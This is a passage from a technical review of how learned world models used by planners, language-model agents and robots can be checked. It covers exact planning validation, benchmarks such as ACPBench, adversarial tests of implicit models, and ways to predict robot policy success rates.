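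A monitor could also switch to a safe fallback when the model's predictions fail, but like Cao and Bansal's filter, it could react only after the first error. The fallback would have to be safe even in situations the model didn't include. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft.

### Where the research stands

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the tools that the proposal needs. The published proofs still cover only small systems. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked on the braking study, where two numbers describe the car's state and reaching an answer for the greyscale version took over 1,000 GPU-hours. If six numbers described the state, a grid with 100 divisions for each would have a trillion cells instead of 10,000. Geng and colleagues'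 way of splitting cells reduces the computation, but it has to work much better before anyone can apply it to a robot in a busy building.

Some researchers now accept that the model will be incomplete and want the certificate to change as the model does. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writes that even the most robust world model can't anticipate every new configuration of an open world. He proposes agents that keep estimating how far their model can be trusted in each part of the environment and update their guarantees as they collect data. When an agent meets something new, a language model would write a small program describing it, a verifier would check the program against the specification, and the language model would revise the program if it failed.

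This is a research agenda, and Delgrange doesn't report a test of the whole system. The verifier in his loop checks whether the program meets the specification, which doesn't show that the program describes the building correctly. Evidence of that has to come from further experience. In his example, a delivery robot in a warehouse has trained mostly in the main corridor and notices a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified, so the robot can stay in the corridor. That works because the robot has a record of where it has been. The record wouldn't help if a forklift turned into the main corridor for the first time, because the robot's certificate covers that route.

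## Checking claims where the true answer can be computed

In a sliding-tile puzzle or a board game, the rules determine everything that can happen. A computer can use them to work out exactly which states are reachable, and researchers can compare the result with a learned model's predictions.

### Search and validation

Planning researchers often write rules in STRIPS, a notation from 1971. A state is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action has a list of facts it needs, a list it adds and a list it removes. An action is available if the state contains every fact it needs, and the next state is

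s′ = (s minus the removed facts) plus the added facts.

Suppose a robot has one key that fits two doors, A and B, and the key breaks in the first lock it opens. Opening A requires "has key", adds "A open" and removes "has key". Opening B works the same way. From the start, the robot can reach a state with A open or a state with B open, and no action is available in either. An exhaustive search therefore finds three reachable states, including the start, and none has both doors open.

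Checking a given plan is simpler. A *validator* goes through the plan one action at a time, checks that the current state has the facts the action needs, and updates the state. Given the plan "open A, open B", it accepts the first action and rejects the second, because the key is gone. If every action passes, it checks that the final state contains the goal.

Computing the true answer can be difficult because the number of states doubles with each additional fact. With 100 facts there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all. Most problems don't require examining nearly that many states, but some require very long plans. Moving a tower of 20 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a validator would have to check each one.

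Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. A computer can always decide this using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Such a method could be used to solve every other problem with the same kind of memory limit quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

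### Ignoring what actions destroy

A much faster test assumes that actions never make a true fact false. In this *delete-relaxed* version of the problem, the robot still has its key after opening door A, so it can open B as well. The relaxed problem therefore allows both doors to be open, although only one can be open in the original problem.

The test can make this kind of mistake but not the opposite one. Take any plan that works in the real problem and follow it in the relaxed one. At every step, the relaxed state contains all the facts in the real state and perhaps some extra ones, so each action is still available. Every fact that the real plan achieves therefore appears in the relaxed problem too. If a third door needs a keycard and no action produces one, that door stays shut in the relaxed problem, which proves that the robot can't open it in reality. (The argument requires that actions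 need facts to be true, never false. A rule that needs a door to be "not locked" can use a separate fact, "unlocked", instead.)

In world-model terms, R lies inside M, as it does when engineers calculate enlarged sets for physical systems. The test can also show that some states are closed off. In the sword-and-shield game, once the agent holds the sword, no action adds the fact "has no sword", so the relaxed problem correctly excludes every later state in which the agent lacks the sword.

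The calculation is fast because facts only accumulate. The computer goes through the list of actions repeatedly, adding any new facts they produce, until a pass adds nothing. With 100 facts and 1,000 actions, this takes at most about 100,000 checks.

A different fast test can show that the two doors are never both open. At the start, exactly one of the facts "has key", "A open" and "B open" is true. Each action removes one of them and adds another, so no more than one is ever true. Facts that can't be true together are *mutually exclusive*. However, because the exact problem is so hard, no known collection of fast tests can identify every unreachable state.

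### Learning rules that can be trusted

An exact answer can still be wrong if the rules used to compute it are wrong or incomplete. If someone forgets to write that a door must be unlocked, the validator will approve a plan to walk through a locked one. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* gives a way to learn rules from records of past actions so that every plan made with them works.

The algorithm begins by assuming that each action has no effects and needs every fact to be both true and false, which makes the action impossible to use. It then corrects these assumptions from the records. Suppose a robot opened a door when it had a key, the door was shut and the light was on. The action evidently doesn't need the light to be off, so the algorithm drops that requirement, along with any others that the record contradicts. It also adds any change it observes, such as the door being open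 afterwards, to the action's effects.

The learned rules still require the light to be on, even if the real action doesn't, so the method misses some real plans. The robot won't plan to open a door in the dark until a record shows someone doing it.

The unnecessary requirements also keep predictions correct when the algorithm misses an effect. Suppose that opening the door switches on the light, but the light was already on in every record. The algorithm can't detect this effect, so the learned action doesn't include it. But the learned action also requires the light to be on beforehand, so the prediction that it will be on afterwards is still correct.

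No other method could safely permit more from the same records, because each remaining requirement was true every time the action succeeded. Any of these requirements might be real, so a planner that ignored one would risk failure.

The rules apply to types of object instead of particular objects, so one recorded trip by a truck from A to B can teach the algorithm about trips between any two places. A statistical bound limits how many records it needs. In a small delivery problem, where a truck can move, load a package and unload it, there are six ways to attach a fact to the objects in an action. To be 95% confident that the learned rules will fail to solve at most 5% of new problems, the number of records needed is

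(1/0.05) × (2 × 6 × ln 3 + ln(1/0.05)) ≈ 324.

In practice the algorithm needed far fewer. On twelve standard planning problems, it recovered the true rules from at most two recorded plans.

Like Aineto and Scala's proofs, the guarantee that every plan works assumes deterministic actions and fully observed states. The learner also needs a record of which action the robot took on which objects, and the real rules must be lists of needed facts and effects, with no effects that occur only under certain conditions. The basic version also assumes that an action never uses the same object in two roles. If someone connects a device to itself and its light comes on, the learner can't determine from the record whether the action lights the device in the first role or the one in the second. In such cases, an extended version permits the action only where its result is certain. The limit on unsolved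 problems also requires new problems to resemble the recorded ones. A warehouse with good sensors might meet all these conditions.

### Asking language models what is reachable

Exact planning tools can also check the answers of language models, which have no such guarantees. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) wrote the questions in *ACPBench* about 13 planning problems, including stacking blocks, carrying cars on a ferry and doing household tasks. They translated the formal rules into English and used planning software to establish the correct answers. The benchmark covers seven skills, including deciding whether a fact can ever become true, deciding whether an action can ever become available, and validating a plan. To validate a plan, the model has to distinguish a working plan from one that contains a meaningless action, one that contains an unavailable action, and one that can be carried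 out but doesn't reach the goal.

Each skill has a set of yes/no questions and a set of multiple-choice questions with four options. Guessing would score about 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on the multiple-choice ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the strongest models, with the yes/no score first. The models saw two worked examples and reasoned step by step.

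| Model | Reachable facts | Reachable actions | Plan validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 / 76.9 | 57.5 / 52.5 | 61.5 / 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59.2 / 80.8 | 65.0 / 65.0 | 77.2 / 62.9 |
| o1-preview | 86.9 / 86.2 | 72.5 / 85.0 | 90.0 / 63.1 |

A short program can easily validate a plan, so 63% is a poor score. But the scores also depended a lot on the prompt. Without the worked examples and the instruction to reason step by step, Llama's yes/no score on reachable facts rose from 59% to 85%. Most of these sets have only 130 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

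The questions about reachable facts are also easier than they look. Kokel and colleagues found facts that are certainly unreachable by using the relaxed problem, mutually exclusive facts, and facts that no action can change. They found reachable facts by running actions and recording the result. A program could therefore get full marks by answering "reachable" unless one of those quick tests ruled the fact out. The benchmark contains no unreachable facts that pass all of the tests, which are the ones a planner would most need help with.

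Kokel and colleagues also trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on similar questions from eight of the problems. On the other five problems, its yes/no score for reachable facts rose from 46% to 82%, and its four-option score from 10% to 56%. So at least some of the weakness came from too little training on such questions. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

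### A street map with impossible streets

A model can also learn the rules implicitly, by predicting what comes next in many examples. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi routes in Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. They then trained language-model-style networks on lists that gave a starting point, a destination and the directions between them, such as "north, north, east". One network was trained only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

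By the usual test, all three networks had learned the map. Almost 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of journeys that weren't in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why this test is too easy. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the game, yet in over 99% of positions every move it could make is legal. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full, and a test of single moves seldom includes such positions.

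They therefore added two tests based on longer sequences. In the *compression* test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, the routes lead to different situations, and the network should recognise the continuations that are possible in only one of them. They also forced detours on the networks by randomly replacing some of the chosen turns with other legal ones. The last three columns of the table show how often the network still produced a valid route for different chances of a detour at each turn.

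| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would affect only about a third of journeys. If the test journeys were similar in length, the fall from 99% to 69% means that the first network failed on nearly every journey that included a detour.

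Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions, adding a false street only when the directions couldn't fit the real ones. Even the network trained on random wandering produced a map with streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one. The network's errors therefore weren't just random mistakes added to an otherwise correct map.

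But that network still produced a valid route 74% of the time when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced by a detour. A network with a badly flawed map can evidently navigate well if its training data include enough of the places that detours lead to.

### Playing chess against the errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, looked for such errors more aggressively. They trained 24 small networks on lists of chess moves and asked whether each one was sound, meaning that it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence. The networks with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

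Each network then played Black against an opponent that tried to provoke an illegal reply rather than win, since a single illegal reply proves that a network is unsound. For each of its legal moves, the opponent calculated how much probability the network would give to illegal replies, and it played the move with the highest value.

None of the networks was sound. The opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against the network trained to predict moves from 10 million random games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. Lutter and colleagues' planner found a path through the bottom of a cup in much the same way, although it was searching for reward rather than errors.

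A network trained on 16 million human games looked much better at first, making illegal moves in just under 39% of games against the strongest opponent. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was staying close to familiar positions, since it had learned to predict sensible moves as well as legal ones. They tested this by starting games with 60 random legal moves, 30 for each player. The network then made illegal moves in 86% of games against the strongest opponent and in about half of games against even the random one.

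They also trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to read the position of the pieces from each network's internal activity. In games where the opponent tried to confuse the probe, most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board. The information was present in the network but apparently had little influence on the move, although researchers sometimes take an accurate probe as evidence that a network uses a model of the board.

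Balogh and Jelasity tested only one small type of network, with 86 million parameters, so much larger models might do better. Their result shows that a model can make legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games and still fail often against an opponent that searches for errors. They tested soundness but not completeness. They also cite earlier theory that learning exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone is impossible in general.

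### Predicting the result of a tool call

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a program that books a flight or makes a payment. An agent can't make a payment five times to find out which attempt works. Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a tool call and then predict its result (*World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, 2025). Their method, DyMo (short for dynamics modelling), trains the model on logs of earlier calls, including failed ones.

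The experiment used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose software checks each call and returns either a pass or an error. The model predicted the result correctly 93.6% of the time. Always predicting the more common result would have been correct about 71% of the time.

Learning to predict results also improved the model's tool calls. In some test cases, no available tool fits the request, so the model should not call one. Adding the prediction data to the first stage of training raised the score on these cases from 58% to 76%. In a later stage, where the model learned from its own attempts, continuing to train its predictions raised the overall score from 82.0% to 86.7%.

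When the agent is in use, it can write several possible calls, predict the result of each and send only the most promising one. The overall score was 84.3% with one candidate and 88.4% with 64. The method also made the agent more consistent. When it chose each attempt from eight candidates, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same request rose from 75.6% to 86.1%.

Guo and colleagues also let the agent refuse a request if it predicted that every candidate would probably fail. With 64 candidates, it refused 13% of requests, and about 94.5% of its remaining calls were correct. For every 100 requests, that is roughly 82 correct calls, 5 wrong ones and 13 refusals, compared with about 88 correct and 12 wrong without refusals. Refusing is worthwhile for payments, where a wrong call is expensive, but probably not for looking up the weather.

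The results are less general than the title suggests. The agent's later training used 80% of the benchmark's prompts, with the rest kept for testing, so its lead over GPT-4o, which scored 82.1%, doesn't come from a fair comparison. Each test also involves only a single exchange, and "pass or error" describes very little of a state, leaving out, for example, how much money will remain in the account.

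The later model was also worse at recognising failures. Guo and colleagues report a true-negative rate below 50%, which normally means that the model predicted success for more than half of the failed calls, although they describe the problem as rejecting too many correct calls. They attribute it to the agent making fewer mistakes as it improves, which leaves it fewer failures to learn from. This resembles the optimism of robot models trained mostly on successful attempts.

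### Choosing how far to look ahead

DyMo predicts the result of one call, but many tasks need several actions in a row. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a world model that predicts the next state of a text-based environment as a written description. Before each action, their agent decides how many steps to imagine, if any. It then uses the world model to predict that many steps, considers whether they show progress or problems, and chooses a real action.

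One version of the agent needs no training beyond that of the world model. Another learns how far to look ahead. It first imitates expert actions, then trains in the environment with a small penalty for each imagined step, which discourages imagining steps that don't help.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the untrained version succeeded 41.4% of the time, while the same language model succeeded 19.3% of the time with ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning and action. The trained version completed 124 of 140 tasks (88.6%), compared with 115 (82.1%) for the best alternative. On a tool-use benchmark, the trained version's pass rate was 68%, compared with 44%.

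Looking ahead may not explain all of these gains. The world model had learned from expert demonstrations that ReAct didn't have. The trained version also practised in the environment, which the alternatives did not, and this may explain some of its advantage over them. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the practice stage, its success rate fell to 71.4%, barely above the 70.7% for plain imitation.

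Because ALFWorld is a program, the researchers could compare each imagined state with the true one, fact by fact. The imagined states became less accurate with each additional step. Yet the agent's success rate rose as it looked further ahead, peaked at three steps and then fell. Beyond three steps, the added errors presumably outweighed the benefit of more foresight. An agent that varied its horizon did better than one with a fixed horizon, and it used less computation.

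Their measure of accuracy, the F1 score, combines two proportions: how many of the predicted facts are true and how many of the true facts are predicted. Suppose a state has 10 true facts. A model that predicts 5 of them and nothing else has an F1 score of 0.67, and so does a model that predicts all 10 along with 10 false ones. The first model might omit that a drawer is locked, while the second might add a key that doesn't exist. Since the program supplies the full list of true facts, researchers could easily report the two proportions separately.

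## Testing imagined outcomes in real trials

No program can supply the facts about a real kitchen or warehouse, so the most direct way to find out what a robot can do there is to let it try. Some claims are much easier to settle by trial than others.

One success proves that an outcome was reachable under the conditions of that trial. If the robot gets into the goal room once, the room was reachable from that starting position, with the door in that state. The robot may not get there often, because even an outcome with a 5% chance can happen on the first try. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 90% of the time takes 29 successes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

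One failed attempt does not prove that an outcome is unreachable. A robot that opens a sticking door 70% of the time still has about a 3% chance of failing three times in a row. In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state will always fail, so one failure does rule out that transition. But the robot may still be able to reach the room behind the door through another entrance.

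Repeated trials in which an outcome never happens limit how common it can be. An outcome with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not appearing in n independent trials, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 trips without a fall, we can therefore be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below about 1% per trip. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trips without a fall, and no number of trips can lower it to zero, just as no number of measurements can prove that a model is conformant.

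The limit also covers only the policies and conditions that someone tried. If the robot turned left in the corridor on all 300 trips, the trips provide no evidence about turning right. If it made all the trips on one dry afternoon, they are closer to a single test of the floor than to 300.

### Planning around failed predictions

A robot can plan around a failure before anyone has worked out its cause. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduces CMAX, a planner that avoids actions whose outcomes the model has predicted wrongly, without correcting the model. In one example, an arm can't lift an object as high as planned because the object is heavier than the model assumes. CMAX only has to detect that the arm didn't end up where the model predicted, whereas correcting the model would mean identifying the mass as the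 problem and estimating its true value.

Every action in CMAX starts with a cost between 0 and 1. After each action, the robot compares the state it reached with the predicted one, much as Cao and Bansal's filter does, but it also remembers the result. If the two states differ, CMAX raises the cost of taking that action in that state to N, the total number of states. A route that avoids all such actions and never repeats a state costs less than N, so the planner chooses it, however long it is, over any route that includes one of them.

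Suppose the goal room has a second entrance at the end of a long hallway. The model's shortest plan goes through the locked door, so the robot tries the door and stays where it is. CMAX then assigns a cost of N to the action "open" at the door, and the next plan uses the hallway.

Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot will reach its goal under one main assumption, which is that the model always contains a route from the robot's current state to the goal that uses no transition the robot has already found to be wrong. If the planner can search all N states each time, the robot needs at most N(w + 1) actions, where w is the number of state–action pairs that the model gets wrong. The robot discovers each wrong pair only once, and it takes at most N actions before it discovers another or reaches the goal. With 100 states and 4 wrong pairs, the limit is 500 actions.

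The building from earlier violates this assumption once the robot tries the door, because the model has no other route to the goal room. The proof also assumes that the robot can reach the goal from every state in the real environment, which excludes pits. CMAX discovers a wrong prediction by acting on it, so it can recover from trying a locked door but not from falling off a ledge.

CMAX can avoid useful actions. In another example, a robot that tries to move one cell on ice slides two cells instead. The slide might be a useful shortcut, but CMAX avoids it because the prediction was wrong. CMAX therefore removes false positives but introduces some false negatives. In a continuous space, where a robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, it penalises the action throughout a sphere around the failure, which can also rule out transitions that the model predicts correctly. CMAX also assumes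 that actions are deterministic, so a single slip on a wet floor would make it avoid an action that nearly always works.

In some tasks, every route includes an action whose outcome the model predicts wrongly. *CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that must repeatedly lift a heavy dumbbell onto a tall table, using a model in which the dumbbell is light. CMAX penalises each lift it tries, so its plans get worse with repetition and may eventually fail.

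CMAX++ keeps a record of what those actions really led to. When an action a in state s has an unexpected result, it estimates the total cost of reaching the goal that way as

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + V(s′),

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action, s′ is the state the robot really reached, and V(s′) is the estimated cost of getting from there to the goal. When the search comes to this action again, it uses Q instead of the model's prediction. It can't look further along that branch, because the model would continue from the wrong state, but it can compare the branch's estimated cost with that of other routes.

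Suppose sliding across the ice costs 1 and leaves the robot with 3 more moves, so Q is 4, while the way round costs 7. CMAX goes round and CMAX++ slides. But the estimates in Q can take many attempts to become accurate, so Vemula and colleagues also propose a version that follows CMAX as long as its route costs no more than α times the CMAX++ route. They lower α towards 1 as the robot repeats the task. With α at 2, the limit would be 8 and the robot would go round the ice, but with α at 1.5, the limit would be 6 and it would slide.

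CMAX++ no longer needs a route free of known errors. It provably completes the task on every repetition, and the cost of its route approaches the lowest possible. It still assumes deterministic actions and an environment without pits.

### Plans that succeed only in the model

A robot that plans from camera images has to recognise its goal as well as predict its movements. Gao and colleagues' planner compares latent states to determine whether it has reached the goal, but the researchers measured real success separately. When a physical arm pushed a 5 cm cube across a table, the trial counted as a success only if the cube finished within 2.5 cm of its target.

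They warn that reaching the goal in the model doesn't guarantee success in the real system. The planner could even stop before finding any action to take, so they require it to build a search tree of a minimum size first.

If a plan reaches the goal in the model but the cube ends up in the wrong place, the model or the goal test has produced a false positive. If the planner finds no plan although one exists, the model may lack an outcome or the search may have missed it. Counting real successes isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Gao and colleagues report the real successes but not how often the plans succeeded in the model, although their account of the failures gives some clues.

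On 30 problems with the physical arm, their best tree planner succeeded 29 times. Two standard optimisers, which repeatedly adjust a batch of action sequences, succeeded 23 times each with the same world model. The gap was widest on the 10 problems where the arm had to go round the cube before pushing it, with 9 successes against 5. When the optimisers failed, the arm hadn't touched the cube. Going round it brings no immediate progress, so the optimisers kept searching near the starting position. Since the tree planner solved most of these problems with the same model, the search was probably at fault rather than the predictions. (Ten problems is a small sample. If two planners were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.)

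Another tree planner, which explores more widely, tended to find longer plans. Gao and colleagues believe that it spent more of its replanning correcting errors that had built up in the model's predictions. It still solved 28 of the 30 problems, so the errors mostly slowed it down rather than making it fail.

Real success varied much more between simulated tasks. The best planner on each task solved all 50 maze problems and 49 of 50 problems pushing a T-shaped block, but only 25 of 50 arranging a rope. Recording whether each rope plan had reached its goal in the model would show whether to improve the predictions or the search. This would take almost no extra computation, because the planner already performs the test.

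### Predicting how often a robot will succeed

Developers also want to know how well a whole policy works, but testing it on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites one evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. If a world model could predict a policy's success rate, developers could compare many versions and test only the best ones on a robot.

In a *closed-loop* test, the policy receives an image from the world model and outputs an action, the model predicts the next image, and the process repeats. An error in one image can change everything the policy does afterwards. A simpler test feeds the model a recording of the actions the policy took in a real trial. This checks whether the model predicts the right consequences, but it doesn't save any trials because the robot has already done them. The recording may also contain clues to the outcome.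 For example, if the robot went back to the same spot and closed its gripper again, the first grasp probably failed.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used recorded actions from six general-purpose robot policies, each with the same 90 real test sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations. Their world model, HF-WM, received the first image and the recorded actions from each evaluation and generated a video of the rest. GPT-5 then judged whether each video showed a success.

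The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 (1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line) and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average. The model also ranked the policies correctly, except that it tied two whose real results differed by a single success. But with only six policies, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.84 to nearly 1.

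*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests on a wider range of policies. The team built 18 policies of varying quality for tasks such as putting a carrot in a bowl, stacking blocks and folding a towel. They ran each policy in 20 real trials and 50 imagined ones, and the correlation between real and imagined success rates was 0.877.

This is lower than HF-WM's figure, but the comparison doesn't show that PlayWorld is the worse model. Closed-loop prediction is harder, and the real success rates came from far fewer trials. A policy that succeeds half the time will often score from 40% to 60% in 20 trials, so even a perfect model wouldn't achieve a correlation of 1.

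Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called WMBench to study which kinds of world model make good evaluators. It has 2,989 recorded trajectories from eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from robot policies. The researchers also took 324,000 short imagined segments from entries to a public competition and chained them into complete closed-loop episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. Three people scored each episode:

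- 3 if the imagined outcome matched the real one and the video was accurate
- 2 if the outcome matched but the video had visible faults
- 1 if the outcome was wrong but the video looked stable
- 0 if the outcome was wrong and the video broke down

The scale sensibly ranks a flawed video with the right ending above a convincing one with the wrong ending. Ma and colleagues found that following the actions accurately over a long episode mattered more than short-term visual realism. Their model, GigaWorld-1, beat strong existing models by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement with real results.

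An average of these scores could still be misleading. A model that scores 3 half the time and 1 the other half gets half the outcomes wrong, yet it has the same average as a model that always scores 2 and predicts every outcome correctly.

### Hallucinated successes

The most common wrong ending is a success that didn't happen, as in *MiraBench*'s example of the milk carton. In a closed-loop test, this error can affect the rest of the trial. Suppose a gripper closes just beside a carrot, but the carrot rises with it in the generated video. The policy then receives images of a carrot in the gripper, moves the gripper to the bowl and opens it, so the imagined trial succeeds even though the real gripper would have been empty.

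Yin and colleagues call this *hallucinated success*. It was the most common error among models trained on human demonstrations, which contain few missed grasps. PlayWorld's training data came from a robot that practised without supervision, sometimes overnight. A vision-language model generated tasks based on the scene, and the robot attempted them with an existing policy that often failed.

The researchers compared six hours of this robot play with six hours of human demonstrations, using a measure of how different the predicted images look from the real ones. Robot play reduced the difference by only about 2% for successful attempts but by about 18% for missed grasps. This is good evidence that the kind of data mattered, since the amount was the same. The model trained on data from human operators playing freely with the objects made the worst predictions of success rates. Yin and colleagues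 suggest that the variety in this data didn't match what robot policies do.

Hallucinated successes also lead to model exploitation when a policy trains inside the model. Yin and colleagues trained policies in PlayWorld and improved their real success rates by up to 65%. Training in a model learned from demonstrations produced a smaller improvement and became unstable. The policy learned to exploit failures that the model had missed, and real success rates then fell.

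Another way to reduce these errors is to alter recorded actions so that they should fail, and then train the model on its own predictions. No real video exists for the altered actions, but some mistakes are obvious without one, such as a cup that hangs in the air after the gripper opens. HF-WM learns from one score for following the actions and another for physical plausibility, and Tu and colleagues found that it needed both. With only the plausibility score, the model tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible movements that didn't match the actions. When it had only the action score, the robot moved correctly but objects behaved impossibly.

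In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used people's labels of faulty videos to train a program that scores plausibility. On 160 altered action sequences, this reduced the share of videos with faulty robot-object interactions from 48% to 6%. But if a gripper closes on the very edge of a block, both a firm grip and a slip may look realistic. Li and colleagues also point out that the scoring program can reward a physically wrong prediction if the camera can't see the contact.

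### What a correlation leaves out

Correlation measures how closely predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, so it can be high even when the predictions are wrong. Suppose three policies really succeed 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and a model predicts 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is 30 points too high. A developer who only wants the best of the three would choose correctly, but one who requires a success rate of 75% would approve the third policy, which fails half the time.

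Hallucinated successes can produce this kind of pattern. Suppose a model correctly predicts every real success but also predicts success for 30% of real failures. Its predicted rate for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37%. For policies that succeed 50% and 90% of the time, the predictions are 65% and 93%. These points also lie on a straight line, so the correlation is again 1. The model overestimates the weakest policy most because that policy fails most often.

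The correlation also depends on the choice of policies. If their real rates have a standard deviation of 30 points and the model's errors have one of 10, the correlation is about 0.95. With the same model errors, it falls to about 0.45 for policies whose real rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points. Developers often need to choose between similar versions of one policy, and the correlation is likely to be lowest in those comparisons.

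A model's predicted success rate can match the real one even when its predictions for individual trials are wrong. Suppose a robot succeeds in trials 1 to 5 and fails in trials 6 to 10, while the model predicts the reverse. Both rates are 50%, but every prediction is wrong. These errors may not matter for estimating an average, but they would badly mislead a planner deciding whether to attempt a particular grasp.

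Some of HF-WM's errors could have cancelled out in this way. An average difference of 2.41 points over six policies with 90 sessions each adds up to 13 sessions, so the model must have predicted at least 13 outcomes incorrectly. The total could be much higher if false positives and false negatives balanced out, but Tu and colleagues don't report it.

One experiment tested whether HF-WM could help a robot choose actions in a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks. At each decision, the policy proposed four short action sequences, HF-WM predicted their results, and another program picked the most promising one. This raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%. The gain is smaller than one might expect from a correlation of 0.983, although this test used different tasks and the predictions covered only 16 steps.

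Li and colleagues give the trial-by-trial results for DreamTrue. They ran four policies in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, on three tasks for a two-armed robot. Each policy made 60 attempts, and 96 of the 240 attempts succeeded. DreamTrue and an earlier model, Ctrl-World, then predicted videos from the recorded actions. People judged the outcomes in the videos without knowing which model had made each one.

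| Model | Correct successes | False positives | False negatives | Correct failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 83 | 26 | 13 | 118 |
| DreamTrue | 85 | 12 | 11 | 132 |

The researchers divided the attempts into 24 groups of ten by policy, task and visual setting. Ctrl-World's success rate for a group differed from the simulator's by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and DreamTrue's by 7.1. Nearly all the improvement came from a drop of more than half in false positives, while false negatives barely changed.

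DreamTrue predicted 97 successes when there were 96, an error of only 0.4 percentage points in the success rate. But it got 23 individual attempts wrong, predicting success for 12 that failed and failure for 11 that succeeded. Because these errors nearly cancel out, the overall rate alone would make the model seem almost perfect.

The result also shows agreement only with a simulator, not with real robots. A simulator simplifies contact and friction, so a model could match it closely and still mispredict how a real gripper behaves. DreamTrue had also trained on other recordings from RoboTwin, which may explain part of its lead if Ctrl-World had not trained on any.

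### A more demanding test

In a better test, researchers would choose the starting positions, run the world model, and record every prediction of success or failure before carrying out any real trials. In the tests of HF-WM and DreamTrue, the policies had acted before the models made their predictions. That order lets researchers adjust the model or the judging rules after seeing the results, even unintentionally.

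A fixed prediction requires a closed-loop test because no recording of the actions exists yet. The researchers should also settle on one judge, either a person or a program such as GPT-5. Giving the judge some real videos with known outcomes would show how many errors come from the judging rather than from the world model.

They would then compare each prediction with its own trial and report false positives and false negatives separately. DreamTrue predicted success in 12 of the 144 trials that failed, a false-positive rate of 8.3%, and failure in 11 of the 96 that succeeded, a false-negative rate of 11.5%. Readers can use these rates to estimate how accurate the model's predictions would be for a different policy. If a new policy succeeded only 10% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, then in 1,000 trials the model would correctly predict about 89 of the 100 successes but also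 predict success in about 75 of the 900 failures. Nearly half of its predicted successes would be wrong, compared with 12% in the original test.

The error rates might change with the policy, so the test needs policies that were not used to build the model. PlayWorld met this requirement reasonably well, since its 18 policies behaved quite differently from the one that collected its training data. If a planner will use the model, the test should also include plans that the planner chose, because its search tends to find the model's errors.

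To find false negatives, researchers can also run a random sample of the plans that fail in the model, as long as a real failure would do no harm. For plans that might break something, a simulator or a padded test area may be the only reasonable option.

Some trials are unpredictable even with a perfect model. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time from the same starting position, predicting success every time will be wrong in 30% of trials. The model should give a probability, which it can estimate by imagining the trial many times. Researchers can score this probability by its squared difference from the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A prediction of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is lower than the average penalty of 0.3 for predicting certain success.

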